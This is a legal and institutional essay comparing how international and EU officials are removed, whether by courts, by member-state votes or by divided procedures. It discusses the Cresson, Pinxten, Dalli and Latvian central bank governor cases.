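# Removing international officials by court or by member-state vote

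## Who can remove an international official, and on what grounds

States create international organisations by treaty, and most of these organisations have a single chief official, such as a director-general or a managing director. The International Criminal Court (ICC) has an elected Prosecutor, who heads its investigations. Member states choose these officials and set the length of their terms in advance. The Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, serves four years. The managing director of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) serves a renewable five-year term (IMF 2024). Members of the European Central Bank's Executive Board serve eight years and cannot serve again. Removal means ending a term early. Many rules allow it only for cause, meaning on grounds known in advance, such as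 serious misconduct or inability to do the job. Other rules require no grounds, and some treaties do not mention removal.

Fixed terms exist to protect independence. An inspector, prosecutor or central banker will eventually make a decision that some government dislikes, and an official who could be dismissed the next day has a strong reason to avoid making it. The Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which also hears employment disputes from many other bodies, addressed this in *Judgment No. 2232*, its 2003 ruling on the dismissal of the head of the chemical weapons inspectorate. The tribunal treated the limited term as one of the guarantees of a chief official's independence. It concluded that the body with the power to appoint could not also have "unfettered discretion" to dismiss, because that would expose officials to pressure and to political change.

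Governments have most influence over an appointment before they know how the person will behave in office. At the IAEA, a candidate for Director General needs two-thirds of the 35-member Board of Governors in a secret ballot, so a large state with some allies can block someone it distrusts. If the official later displeases that state, it can no longer use its blocking vote, but it can wait for the term to end, withhold money, or try to end the term early. Early removal is the quickest of these, and a credible threat of it may be enough without a vote. Renewable terms create a milder form of pressure, since an official who wants a second term has to keep the voters content towards the end of the first. A term that nobody can cut short protects officials from the threat of removal, but it also protects those who take bribes or harass staff, so the debate is mostly about who should be able to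 remove an official and under what conditions.

### The steps inside a removal

Removal involves at least five steps, and a different body can be responsible for each. The first four are bringing an accusation, establishing what happened, deciding whether those facts amount to a ground for removal, and deciding whether to remove the official. A court or tribunal may then be able to review the result.

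The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) set out who does what at twelve UN agencies in FAO's *Information Note* (2025). Five of them show how far the arrangements differ:

| Agency | Receives the accusation | Investigates | Can order interim measures | Takes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation (ICAO) | UN oversight office | UN oversight office | No express rule | Council of member states |
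| Health (WHO) | Its own oversight office | External investigator | Officers of the Executive Board | Assembly of all members |
| Post (UPU) | No rule | Executive Council | Chair of the Executive Council | Executive Council |
| Meteorology (WMO) | UN oversight office | UN oversight office | President, consulting a disciplinary committee | President, consulting that committee or the Executive Council |
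| Education and culture (UNESCO) | Its own oversight office | UN oversight office | No express rule | No express rule |

At the postal union, one committee of states investigates and then judges its own findings. At the aviation agency, outside investigators control every step except the last and can close the case themselves. Ten of the twelve agencies specify who makes the final decision, and none gives it to a court.

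Whoever controls the first step of a procedure can stop it from going further. The World Health Organization adopted its first procedure for investigating a Director-General in May 2025, after six years of talks. Under it, the agency's oversight office, which reports to the Director-General, must first find that an allegation deserves further analysis. Health Policy Watch's *WHA Approves First-Ever Procedure for Investigating a WHO Director General* reasonably called this a loophole. Making accusations easy is also risky, and the FAO's legal committee noted that allegations against that agency's head could be politically motivated.

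States also disagree about what role they should play in fact-finding. At the WHO, Poland, speaking for the European Union and others, wanted an independent body to investigate. Iraq, speaking for the Eastern Mediterranean states, said that the organs of member states should oversee and manage these cases. The compromise lets the Executive Board refuse a full investigation even when the external investigator and a committee of outside experts both want one. FAO members leaned towards less state control. FAO's *Recommendation 7 of the JIU Report* (2025) describes a draft in which members called fact-finding an "impartial technical exercise", so they would have no veto over an outside investigator's decision to open an investigation. They would still decide whether to start disciplinary proceedings, and many insisted that the final decision stay with the full conference of members.

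Deciding whether the facts amount to a ground for removal is separate from deciding that the official must be removed. A vote of member states often settles both at once, and the states need not give reasons. The distinction matters because the same facts might be serious misconduct, a lesser fault that calls for a reprimand, or no fault at all.

*Review of the State of the Investigation Function* (Roscher, 2020), a study for the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, found that only a few specialised agencies had procedures for handling allegations against their own heads. It recommended that all adopt them by the end of 2021. In September 2025 the ILO was still writing its procedure, and the International Maritime Organization had no specific one.

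### Four routes out of office

In *judicial removal*, a court itself decides to remove the official. The standard example is the European Central Bank's Executive Board. If the Board or the bank's Governing Council applies to the EU Court of Justice, the Court can compulsorily retire a Board member who is guilty of serious misconduct or no longer meets the conditions for the job.

In *judicial review of removal*, a political or administrative body removes the official, and a court can annul the removal. For example, national authorities appoint and dismiss the governors of the EU's national central banks, but under Article 14.2 of the central banks' common statute, the governor or the European Central Bank's Governing Council can challenge a dismissal before the Court of Justice within two months.

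Judicial removal and judicial review of a removal differ in whether the official has already been removed when the case reaches the court. In judicial removal, the official stays in office unless the applicant persuades the court to remove them. Judicial review comes after another body has removed the official, and that decision stands if the official does not sue in time. People often confuse the two procedures, and the European rules make this easy because the same court in Luxembourg has both powers, under one statute and on nearly the same grounds.

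*Political removal* is removal by a vote of governments, with or without a required ground. The IMF's founding treaty requires no finding of misconduct to remove the managing director, who "shall cease to hold office when the executive board so decides". Central Banking's *IMF could remove Strauss-Kahn from post if required* pointed out this clause after New York police arrested the managing director, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, in 2011. The board did not have to use it, because Strauss-Kahn resigned within days. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

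In a *divided procedure*, judges or a judicial panel assess the case and states take the final decision, or the other way round. *Q&A on the Disciplinary Proceedings involving the ICC Prosecutor* (2026), by the International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH) and five other groups, describes the version the ICC used for its Prosecutor. UN investigators gathered the facts, three outside judges gave non-binding advice on whether those facts amounted to misconduct, and the member states had the power to decide on removal by secret ballot and absolute majority.

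The categories overlap when a court agrees to hear a complaint about a removal that states voted for, as happened after the chemical weapons dismissal. The rules do not always specify whether a court can hear such a complaint. FIDH describes this as an open question for the ICC's Prosecutor.

### Suspension

A suspension bars the official from working while the case is pending, but the official keeps the post. At the ICC, the Bureau, an executive committee of member states, can suspend an official if the allegations are serious enough. The official is still paid, and the rules do not class suspension as a punishment. Such a power is clearly useful when the accused is the witnesses' superior.

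A long suspension, though, can have nearly the same effect as removal. A government that wants an official out of the way achieves that while the suspension lasts, and the official's term keeps running, so an eighteen-month suspension uses up more than a third of a four-year appointment. Latvia argued in 2018 that it had only suspended its central bank governor and that Article 14.2 therefore did not apply. The case note *A National Measure Annulled by the European Court of Justice* (2020) recounts that the Court disagreed, partly because the drafters had meant to shield central banks from all political pressure. In FAO's comparison of twelve agencies, only six name anyone who can order interim measures against the head.

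### Administrative tribunals and what they can order

Unlike an executive dismissed by a private company, a dismissed international official usually cannot sue in the local courts, because international organisations have immunity from national courts. This immunity stops a host country's judges from supervising the organisation, but without a substitute it would leave employees with no court at all. The legal affairs committee of the Council of Europe (2017) took the view that international civil servants must have the same access to a tribunal as employees under national law.

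Administrative tribunals are courts for employment disputes between international organisations and the people who work for them. The ILO's tribunal is one of the most widely used, and its powers come from the *Statute of the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization*. Its seven judges, each of a different nationality, serve five-year terms, renewable once, and normally sit in panels of three. An organisation accepts the tribunal's jurisdiction by declaration and can withdraw that declaration, after which the tribunal takes no new complaints against it. A complainant must first exhaust internal appeals and then has ninety days to file, and the tribunal's judgment is final.

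These rules fit ordinary staff better than they fit the head of an organisation. In the chemical weapons case, the organisation argued that its former Director-General was not a "staff member" and that a vote of its member states was a political decision that no employment court could review. The ILO Administrative Tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that ending an international civil servant's appointment early is an administrative decision, even when the reasons are political and the organisation's highest body makes the decision. The judges also held that they could not send him to the internal appeals body first, because it had been set up under his own authority and his successor would have made the final decision. The organisation suggested negotiation, mediation or arbitration instead, but he could not have forced it into any of these, so the tribunal was the only court he could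 go to. UNESCO had avoided this dispute over jurisdiction in 1999 by writing the tribunal's jurisdiction into its Director-General's contract.

A court that finds a removal unlawful can cancel the decision in law (annulment), return the official to the post (reinstatement), or award compensation. A chief official is more likely to win annulment without reinstatement, because filing a complaint with the ILO tribunal does not suspend the dismissal and the organisation can install a successor while the judges deliberate. Under its statute, the tribunal awards compensation where cancelling the decision is not "possible or advisable". In the 2003 case, it annulled the dismissal and awarded the former Director-General, who had not asked for his job back, the salary due for the rest of his term plus 50,000 euros. More recently, *ILO tribunal rules against WTO in ex-DDGs contract dispute* (Kanth,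 2026) reported that the tribunal had ordered the World Trade Organization to compensate two deputy heads whose contracts it had ended almost five years before.

Money is an even more likely outcome at other tribunals. When the UN Dispute Tribunal rescinds a dismissal, its statute requires it to set a sum that the employer may pay instead of taking the person back. Compensation for harm is additional and normally capped at two years' net base salary, according to the UN Dispute Tribunal's *Judgment No. UNDT/2022/025* (2022). A bill of that size, paid by the organisation, does little to deter a government determined to remove an official.

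### Treaties with no removal clause

Some treaties, such as the Statute of the IAEA, provide for appointing the head of the organisation but not for removing them. Under Article VII, the Board of Governors appoints the Director General for four years, with the approval of the General Conference of all members. The Director General works under the Board's authority and control and may not take instructions from outside the agency. No article provides for ending the term early. The only reference to dismissal concerns "staff", and the next paragraph mentions "the Director General and the staff" separately, which suggests but does not prove that the drafters did not have the Director General in mind.

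Article VI lets the Board decide most questions by a simple majority of those voting. If the Board treated removal as one of those questions, 18 votes in a full meeting could dismiss someone whose appointment required 24. The Statute does not prevent this, though a Board regulation or a term in the contract could.

In the chemical weapons case, the two sides read such a gap in opposite ways. The Director-General argued that the treaty gave member states the power to appoint and to renew but not to dismiss, so he was entitled to finish his term unless he committed a crime or something close to one. The organisation replied that the treaty did provide legal grounds for dismissal, and that a loss of confidence grave enough to endanger the organisation justified using them. The tribunal accepted neither argument in full. It left room for early dismissal in cases of grave misconduct, provided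 that the official could first present a defence to an independent and impartial body.

### Three positions

Supporters of removal by a court argue that only judges independent of governments can tell real misconduct from a pretext, so no official should lose office until a court has ruled. Supporters of removal by member states argue that the governments that create, fund and answer for an organisation must be able to replace a head they have lost confidence in. Supporters of a divided procedure argue that judges are better at weighing evidence and states at deciding who should lead, so each should do only that part.

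## The case for removal by a court: the European Union's rules

Supporters of removal by a court worry mainly about officials who keep their jobs by giving in to governments that could vote them out. Before a sensitive inspection report or an interest rate decision, a minister can privately remind the official of that power. If the official gives way, outsiders notice nothing. Supporters therefore object to governments having the power at all, because better voting rules might make removals fairer but would leave the threat in place.

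A government's threat to remove an official is weaker when a court makes the decision, because a court needs evidence. Judges act on an application that lists specific complaints, hear the official's answer, decide whether the evidence proves each complaint, and publish their reasons. A government that dislikes an official's decisions can still threaten to start a case, but it needs to prove misconduct to win. An honest official therefore has little to fear, provided that the government cannot put pressure on the judges too.

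The European Union applies this reasoning to its central bankers. The EU treaties forbid the people who run the European Central Bank (ECB) and the national central banks from taking instructions from governments, and governments have promised not to try to influence them. Protection against dismissal supports that promise. In *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott delivered on 19 December 2018*, Kokott (2018) advised the EU Court of Justice on the case of the Latvian governor and explained that governors have special protection partly because their independence is essential for stable prices. The ECB argued in that case that, outside exceptional circumstances, a governor should stay in office until an independent tribunal has convicted them.

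### Who can apply, and on what grounds

EU law gives the Court of Justice the power to remove several kinds of official. These include European Commissioners, members of the ECB's Executive Board, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU administration, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who checks how EU bodies handle personal data. The European Chief Prosecutor, who leads the office that prosecutes crimes against the EU budget, and members of the European Court of Auditors, which audits EU spending, have similar protection. In the table, TFEU stands for the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, and the Council is where member states' ministers vote.

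| Official | Provision | Who can apply | Ground | What the Court can order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioner | Article 247 TFEU | Council (by simple majority) or Commission | No longer meets the conditions for the job, or serious misconduct | Compulsory retirement |
| Commissioner, including after leaving office | Article 245 TFEU | Council (by simple majority) or Commission | Breach of the obligations of the office | Compulsory retirement, or loss of pension or other benefits |
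| ECB Executive Board member | Article 11.4, ECB Statute | ECB Governing Council or Executive Board | No longer meets the conditions for the job, or serious misconduct | Compulsory retirement |
| Ombudsman | Article 228 TFEU | European Parliament | No longer meets the conditions for the job, or serious misconduct | Dismissal |
| Chief Prosecutor | Regulation 2017/1939 | Parliament, Council or Commission | No longer able to do the job, or serious misconduct | Dismissal |
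| Data Protection Supervisor | Regulation 2018/1725 | Parliament, Council or Commission | No longer meets the conditions for the job, or serious misconduct | Dismissal, or loss of pension or other benefits |
| Member of the Court of Auditors | Article 286(6) TFEU | Court of Auditors | No longer meets the conditions or obligations of the job | Loss of office, or of pension or other benefits |

Most of the grounds follow the wording of *Article 247* closely. None mentions poor results, unpopular decisions or a loss of confidence. The word "may" in these clauses leaves the judges free to find a breach and impose no penalty.

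The Court of Justice cannot start a case itself, so each clause depends on some other body deciding to apply. Which body can apply affects how much protection the official gets. In the Council, 14 of the 27 governments are enough to bring a case against a Commissioner. Only the ECB's own governing bodies can bring one against a member of its Executive Board. The Court of Auditors' own rules of procedure make bringing a case much harder than it is in the Council. The accused member first answers a preliminary report in writing and in person. The other members then vote by secret ballot, and the case goes to the Court of Justice only if four-fifths of the members agree.

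### Cresson: a breach without a penalty

Édith Cresson, the Commissioner for research and education from 1995 to 1999, wanted to hire an acquaintance, a dental surgeon named Berthelot, as a personal adviser. At 66, he was too old for a post in a Commissioner's private office, and hers had no adviser's post free. The Commission's administration took him on as a visiting scientist instead. He did no scientific work, advised Cresson full time, and stayed longer than the 24 months the rules allowed.

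The Commission sued in 2004, and the judges ruled in July 2006. *The Court declares that Mrs Edith Cresson acted in breach* (2006), the Court of Justice's press release on the ruling, sets out the test. Commissioners must observe the highest standards of conduct, but only a breach of a certain gravity counts against them under the treaty. The Berthelot appointment met that test because Cresson asked for it after officials had explained that the rules did not allow it. The judges found too little evidence for another of the Commission's complaints, about contracts offered to a second acquaintance, a lawyer.

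A Belgian court had already decided not to pursue criminal charges over Berthelot's appointment, and Cresson argued that this should settle the matter. The Court of Justice disagreed and assessed the conduct itself. Under these clauses, an official can therefore be in serious breach without having committed a crime.

The case damaged Cresson's reputation, but she lost nothing else. Advocate General Geelhoed had proposed taking half of the former Commissioner's pension, according to the Court of Justice's *In the opinion of Advocate General Geelhoed, Mrs Cresson is correctly accused* (2006), but the judges decided that the finding of a breach was penalty enough. They ruled almost eleven years after Berthelot's first contract began. The Commission caused much of that delay by not sending Cresson a formal statement of its complaints until January 2003.

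### Pinxten: two-thirds of a pension

Karel Pinxten was a member of the Court of Auditors from 2006 to 2018. The auditors passed information about their colleague to the EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, whose investigators searched the auditors' premises in November 2017. Pinxten's second term ended the following April. In February 2019 the Court of Auditors brought five complaints to the Court of Justice:

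- misuse of the institution's money, cars and drivers for private or unrelated activities, with disputed expenses that included hunting parties and a stay in Cuba
- misuse of tax privileges through fuel cards
- false insurance claims for two supposed accidents involving Pinxten's official car
- undeclared work for a political party and as manager of a property company
- a conflict of interest, because Pinxten had offered to rent a flat to the EU's foreign policy chief, whose service Pinxten's section audited

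In *European Court of Auditors v Karel Pinxten* (2021), the Court of Justice upheld the conflict-of-interest complaint in full and three others at least in part, but dismissed the insurance complaint. The judges' reasoning on the insurance complaint is a good example of what supporters of judicial removal want from a court. Only the testimony of Pinxten's driver linked Pinxten to the false claims, and the driver's story kept changing. He first told the auditors' internal inquiry that he had been at the wheel during the 2011 accident. In early October 2017 he told OLAF that he did not think Pinxten had asked him to complete the accident report. Two weeks later he was "inclined" to think that Pinxten had, and by December he was "positive". The judges saw no reason to believe only the last version. The employee in charge of the drivers had also denied that Pinxten was involved and described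 false insurance claims as a routine practice in that department.

Governments voting on whether to keep Pinxten would have had no reason to separate the accusation about insurance claims from the rest. Many would presumably have read the OLAF report, concluded that he should go, and left that accusation on his record. The judges used much of the evidence OLAF had collected, but they also examined whether OLAF had obtained it lawfully.

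In setting the penalty, the judges considered the breaches particularly serious. Pinxten had broken the rules deliberately and repeatedly, had often tried to hide it, and had profited financially while working for the institution that checks the EU's spending. In Pinxten's favour, nobody had questioned the quality of twelve years of work, and the Court of Auditors' vague rules and weak checks had made the abuses easier. The judges took away two-thirds of Pinxten's pension. The Court of Auditors separately demanded that Pinxten repay €153,407. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, largely upheld that demand in September 2024, according to Agence Europe's *Court of Auditors decision requiring Karel Pinxten to repay €153,000*.

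The lack of an appeal is a difficulty for supporters of judicial removal. Pinxten complained about it, and the Court of Justice answered that one hearing before an independent tribunal was sufficient. An official who loses there has no further recourse, whereas an official dismissed by governments can sometimes challenge the decision in court.

The other difficulty is selective enforcement. Judicial removal protects officials well against invented charges but rather poorly against true ones brought for a bad reason. Pinxten claimed that other members had behaved similarly, and the judges replied that, even if this were true, it would not make Pinxten's own conduct lawful. That is ordinary legal reasoning, but it does not fully protect officials' independence. When many people break a rule, whoever decides whether to apply to the court can pursue the one whose decisions they dislike, and the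 judges will consider only whether the accusation is true. Requiring a four-fifths majority of colleagues in a secret ballot makes this hard to do, but requiring a simple majority in the Council offers much less protection.

### No sitting official removed for misconduct

The Court of Justice appears never to have removed a sitting official for misconduct. *Cresson* was its first decision under the treaty article on Commissioners' obligations, and it came almost seven years after Cresson had left office. Pinxten had left more than nine months before the auditors applied to the Court. By then the Court could not order compulsory retirement and could only take away the pension.

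The closest recent case, that of Teodora Georgieva, never reached the Court of Justice. The European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO) has one European Prosecutor from each participating country, and only the Court can dismiss them for serious misconduct. On 25 February, EPPO (2026) announced that its College, the body in which these prosecutors sit, had found Georgieva, the Bulgarian member, guilty of serious misconduct in connection with the office's investigations. The College could not ask the Court to dismiss her, so it informed the Parliament, the Council and the Commission, which could. Georgieva remained suspended and EPPO withheld her pay.

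The Chief Prosecutor, Laura Kövesi, said 24 prosecutors had unanimously judged the breaches serious enough to seek dismissal, according to BTA's *European Chief Prosecutor Defends Disciplinary Case Against Bulgaria's European Prosecutor*. But on 15 July 2026, thirteen days before Georgieva's term ended, EPPO closed the case with a reprimand. It cited the approaching end of the term and the opinions of the three institutions, but did not disclose those opinions.

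This may partly be a case of a guilty official escaping because politicians would not act. But a disciplinary board of current and former senior EU officials, which also found Georgieva guilty, recommended only a reprimand. The case shows that a judicial procedure can lapse without any judge considering it if the bodies entitled to apply do not do so before the official's term ends.

Applicants have the same discretion over former officials. In early 2026 two law professors, Alberto Alemanno and Laurent Pech, asked the Commission to act on allegations about Peter Mandelson, the trade Commissioner from 2004 to 2008. Seibert (2026), replying for the Commission in March, wrote that it took the allegations very seriously and had referred them to OLAF. Ara's *Peter Mandelson, investigated for possible fraud during his time as European Commissioner* (2026) reports that OLAF confirmed in April that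 it was investigating. The Good Lobby, a campaign group, argues in *Mandelson Epstein allegations why OLAF isn't enough* that the Commission must make its own assessment and take any established breach to the Court. Article 245 allows the Commission to apply to the Court, but it does not clearly impose such a duty and leaves open what happens if the Commission chooses not to apply.

With so few cases, it is hard to say how well judicial removal works. The absence of removals might mean that the clauses deter misconduct, that guilty officials resign before anyone applies, or that the bodies entitled to apply avoid a public fight. The two judgments show that the Court will reject weak complaints and can impose a heavy financial penalty, but they are weak evidence of how it would handle an official who is still in office and giving orders to the witnesses. *Pinxten* took 31 months from application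 to judgment, more than half of a Commissioner's five-year term. A case against a sitting official would probably be quicker, because the Court can move faster in urgent cases, as it did for the Latvian governor.

### How Dalli left without a judgment

The main objection to the EU model is that Commissioners can also lose office by political means, without a court. Under Article 234 TFEU, the European Parliament can censure the Commission by two-thirds of the votes cast, if these are also a majority of all members. The whole Commission must then resign, which makes censure a clumsy response to one person's misconduct. Article 17(6) of the Treaty on European Union offers a much simpler route, requiring a Commissioner to resign if the Commission's President asks. The President does not have to prove misconduct or go to court.

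John Dalli, the Maltese health Commissioner, left office in October 2012 facing the possible use of this power. Swedish Match, a tobacco company, had complained to the Commission about a request for €60 million in return for influence over EU tobacco law. According to Costa (2015), a law lecturer critical of how the Commission handled the case, OLAF reported on 15 October that it had no conclusive evidence that Dalli was involved in the request. It did have some evidence that he at least knew a Maltese businessman was using his name to seek money.

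The next day the Commission's President, José Manuel Barroso, met Dalli with two press releases already drafted. One announced a voluntary resignation and the other a resignation at the President's request. Barroso showed Dalli the covering letter of OLAF's report but would not let him see the report itself, saying it was confidential. Dalli asked for 24 hours to consult a lawyer, but Barroso gave him 30 minutes, and Dalli resigned.

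Dalli then asked the General Court to annul what he described as Barroso's decision to end his term. According to vLex's *Dalli turns to court*, he argued that Barroso had no power to make that decision, because Articles 245 and 247 reserve removal to the Court. Barroso testified in July 2014 that Dalli had resigned unambiguously and "of his own will" (Barroso 2014, *Statement by President Barroso as a witness*).

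In May 2015 the judges dismissed the case as inadmissible. They accepted that Barroso was determined that Dalli should leave and would have used Article 17(6) if necessary, according to Agence Europe's *Court rules Dalli resigned voluntarily*. They also accepted that he had pressed more and more insistently for a resignation. But he had never clearly made a formal request under Article 17(6), so the judges saw no decision to annul. On appeal, the Court of Justice agreed that alluding to a power is different from using it.

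Dalli also sued for damages and lost in 2019. The General Court's *The Court dismisses the action brought by the former European Commissioner* (2019) reports that the judges found no proof of unlawful conduct by OLAF or the Commission. The Court of Justice upheld that result, according to its *The Court confirms the dismissal of the action* (2021). Article 247 would have required the Commission to prove serious misconduct to a court, but after more than eight years it had never had to do so.

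Costa compares Dalli's exit to constructive dismissal, in which an employer makes someone's position impossible and then treats the departure as voluntary. He regards the refusal to show Dalli the report as a clear violation of the right to answer the evidence. Judge Forwood raised a similar concern at the hearing. According to MaltaToday's *Live-blog of Dalligate hearing in European Court of Justice*, he asked whether Dalli could realistically have given Barroso a convincing answer without seeing the report.

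The same hearing also produced a serious argument for Barroso's approach, which was that the decision "had to be political" because delay would have left the Commission to rumour and speculation. The Commission had some reason to fear this, since the whole Commission under Jacques Santer had resigned in 1999 amid allegations of fraud and mismanagement. OLAF's findings might also have been too weak to win a case under Article 247, yet strong enough for a President to lose confidence in a colleague. If so, insisting on a judgment would have meant keeping a health Commissioner whom the President no longer trusted while the Commission was working on tobacco legislation.

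That argument has some force for Commissioners, who are politicians and belong to a team that Parliament can dismiss as a whole. It is much weaker for officials whose job is to check or resist governments. Unlike with Commissioners, no EU clause allows anyone to demand the resignation of an ECB Executive Board member, the Ombudsman or the Data Protection Supervisor. A government could still press one of them to leave quietly, but an official who refused would stay in office unless a body entitled to apply to the Court did so and won.

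## The Latvian central bank governor's suspension and the 2019 judgment

On 26 February 2019, the Court of Justice used its power to review the removal of a national central bank governor for the first time. It annulled a Latvian order that had kept Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of the Bank of Latvia, from doing his job for a year. Two Latvian courts have since found him guilty in a bribery case, so supporters of judicial protection have to explain why the judges were right to let him return to work.

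### One governor, two offices

Latvia's parliament appoints the governor of the national central bank for a six-year term. Like the governors of all euro countries' central banks, the governor also sits on the ECB's Governing Council, which decides monetary policy for the whole euro area and makes the final decisions on bank supervision. A euro country that removes its governor therefore also removes a member of an EU body. Without some protection, a government could use the threat of dismissal to influence interest rates in every other euro country.

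Article 14.2 of the central banks' common statute limits that threat. A governor's term must last at least five years, and a country can remove a governor from office only if the governor no longer fulfils the conditions required for the job or is guilty of serious misconduct. A governor or Governing Council that challenges a removal must argue that the decision breaches the EU treaties or a rule of law relating to their application. The claimant has two months to bring the challenge, counted from the decision's publication, from notice of it or, if there was neither, from the day the claimant learns of it.

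The Governing Council's right to sue matters because a governor may not want to fight the authority that made the appointment. René Smits, a professor of the law of economic and monetary union, made this point in 1997 and repeated it in the case note *A National Measure Annulled by the European Court of Justice*. These cases also skip the General Court, which normally hears challenges of this kind first. Kokott explained that disputes over a governor's removal need a quick answer, which is a reason not to have two levels of court.

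Latvia's own law was stricter in one respect. Only parliament could dismiss the governor, and it could do so for serious misconduct only after a criminal conviction had taken effect.

### The arrest and the ban

The accusations came from people connected with Trasta Komercbanka, a private Latvian bank whose licence the ECB withdrew in March 2016 because of concerns about its capital and its controls against money laundering. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Rimšēvičs v. Latvia* (2022) summarises two written statements that Latvia's anti-corruption office, KNAB, received on 15 February 2018. A member of the bank's management board wrote that Rimšēvičs had solicited a bribe, and that he had paid the governor in cash in 2013 and 2014 in return for help with Latvia's financial regulator. One of the bank's main shareholders wrote that in 2009 or 2010 he had spent $10,000 to $15,000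 on a fishing trip with the governor to Kamchatka, in the Russian Far East, also in return for help with the regulator.

KNAB opened an investigation the same day. It searched the governor's office and home on 16 February and arrested him the next day, when he came to its offices with a lawyer. Rimšēvičs denied the allegations. While he was in custody, the finance minister urged him to give up his post during the investigation, according to Euronews' *Latvia Central Bank governor detained by anti-graft agency* (2018).

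On 19 February KNAB released him on bail of €100,000 and declared him a suspect. It alleged that he had taken at least €100,000 in return for not obstructing Trasta and for helping it deal with the regulator. KNAB also barred him from performing his duties as governor, from leaving Latvia without permission and from approaching certain people.

A deputy head of KNAB, the investigating agency, had therefore come close to removing the governor from office without a conviction, although Latvian law reserved that power for parliament. The prime minister supervised KNAB, but not its decisions in corruption investigations. On 27 February, a Riga judge dismissed the governor's challenge to the work and travel bans. Rimšēvičs sued Latvia at the Court of Justice on 16 March (Case C-202/18), and the ECB did the same on 3 April (Case C-238/18). The Court expedited both cases and decided them together.

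### The interim order of July 2018

The ban also left Latvia without a vote at the ECB's policy meetings, according to a Reuters report that Trend carried. The ECB's rules let a governor who cannot attend for a long period appoint an alternate, but KNAB's restrictions prevented Rimšēvičs from appointing one. The ECB therefore asked the Court for temporary measures while the case was pending.

On 20 July 2018 the Court's Vice-President ordered Latvia to suspend the restrictions to the extent that they stopped Rimšēvičs from naming an alternate. The Vice-President reasoned that the long absence of a voting governor or alternate could do "serious and irreparable damage" to the ECB. The Governing Council needs a quorum to take decisions, and it is meant to represent the whole euro area. The Vice-President refused everything else the ECB had asked for at this stage.

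The order protected the ECB but did little for Rimšēvičs. Latvia's vice-governor could now take part in the Governing Council, while the governor remained barred from his job for another seven months. Even this limited order was hard to carry out. Prosecutors changed the restrictions on 25 July. Rimšēvičs complained, and in August another Riga judge found that the new terms contradicted each other and could not be enforced, so the prosecutors had to change them again.

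### Why a temporary ban counted as removal

Latvia argued that it had only suspended Rimšēvičs, relying partly on its own law, under which only parliament could end the link between a governor and the central bank. It added that the vice-governor had the same legal guarantees of independence and could do the work in the meantime.

The judges rejected this argument after considering how such bans work in practice as well as what the drafters intended. A temporary ban puts pressure on a governor, especially if the authorities can lift it depending on how the governor behaves. If Article 14.2 did not cover temporary bans, a country could also avoid review by issuing one after another. Latvian law allowed this ban to last up to 22 months. Counted from 19 February 2018, that period would have ended in December 2019, two days before the end of Rimšēvičs's term.

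Kokott had advised the Court to reach the same conclusion. In her view, the Court should consider whether a measure actually prevented the governor from working, whatever national law called it. She also considered it irrelevant whether the Bank of Latvia had continued to run smoothly, because Article 14.2 protects the governor's personal independence as well as the bank's daily operations.

Latvia also argued that the Court would be interfering in a criminal case and giving governors immunity from prosecution. EU law prevents the Court from reviewing national police operations in some circumstances, but the judges replied that this restriction applies to the treaty chapters on police and criminal justice cooperation, and that KNAB's ban raised a question under a different provision. Latvia could still investigate, charge and try its governor, but it could not use its rules of criminal procedure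 to take away a power that the treaties gave the Court.

Kokott also tried to reassure investigators, suggesting that if they could show that an investigation required a governor's absence, they could probably show serious misconduct too. This seems optimistic, because the risk that a suspect will destroy documents or pressure witnesses is often greatest in the first days, when investigators have the least evidence.

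### Why the Court could annul a national decision

EU courts normally annul only the acts of EU bodies. When a country breaks EU law, the Court of Justice declares the breach, and the country must then correct it itself. If the judges annulled the ban, Rimšēvičs could return to work straight away, but if they only declared it unlawful, he would have to wait for the Latvian authorities to lift it.

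Kokott recommended a declaration, which was all that Rimšēvičs and the ECB had requested. She noted that the heads of the national central banks had drafted the statute in English, and that their text provided only that a decision "may be referred to the Court of Justice". The French version provides for an action "against" the decision, which sounds more like annulment, but she attributed that to "the hazards of translation". She also argued that annulling a national decision would intrude so seriously on a country's powers that the treaties would have to allow it expressly. A declaration would still bind Latvia, and the Commission could sue if Latvia ignored it.

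The judges disagreed and annulled the ban. They pointed out that Article 14.2 closely resembles Article 263 TFEU, the general rule on annulling EU acts. Both allow the person a decision concerns to sue within two months and argue that it breaches the treaties. The judges also described the system of euro central banks as a "novel legal construct", in which national and EU institutions work so closely together that the two legal orders are less sharply separated than usual.

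The judges' practical argument was stronger than their comparison of the texts. A declaration would leave a governor's return to the national authorities, and Article 14.2 exists to protect governors from pressure by those authorities. Smits detects some doubt in the judgment about whether Latvia would have complied with a mere declaration. The confusion over the interim order in the summer of 2018 gave the judges some reason for it.

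Lawyers have disagreed about how far this reasoning extends. Jürgen Bast, writing on Verfassungsblog (2019), emphasised that the Court had gone beyond what the claimants wanted. Bast also warned, in a passage that Smits quotes, that if an EU court can declare a national act void, a national court might claim the same power over an EU act. Smits thinks this fear is exaggerated, because national courts that want to defy the Court of Justice can already do so in other ways.

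Daniel Sarmiento, who represented the ECB in the case, called the judgment "a genuine constitutional moment" and expected similar rulings in areas such as bank supervision. Smits welcomed the result but doubted it would spread, because he knew of no other treaty provision that allowed a direct challenge of this kind. Alicia Hinarejos also thought any extension would probably stay tied to the ECB's independence. Smits and Hinarejos seem more likely to be right, since the judges relied heavily on the wording of Article 14.2 and on the unusual structure of the central banking system. Officials elsewhere therefore cannot count on a court to create this remedy, and their treaties would have to provide it.

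### What "sufficient indications" requires

The Court then had to decide how much Latvia needed to prove. The ECB, Kokott and the judges each gave a different answer.

| Source of the test | What a country must show before barring a governor from work |
|---|---|
| The ECB | Normally, a conviction by an independent court; in exceptional circumstances, other grounds such as established or undisputed evidence |
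| Kokott | A court judgment confirming the facts, or evidence precise and consistent enough to convince the Court firmly that they happened |
| The Court's judgment | "Sufficient indications" of serious misconduct capable of justifying the ban |

The judges' test appears to be the easiest to meet. The alleged conduct must be serious enough to justify keeping the governor from work, and the country must show the Court evidence that points to that conduct. In this case, the judges accepted that bribery, if proved, would be serious misconduct.

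The judges did not ask for more because they did not want to take over the Latvian courts' task of deciding whether Rimšēvičs was guilty, or to interfere with the investigation. They also accepted that a country may need to suspend a governor to prevent obstruction, often long before a trial.

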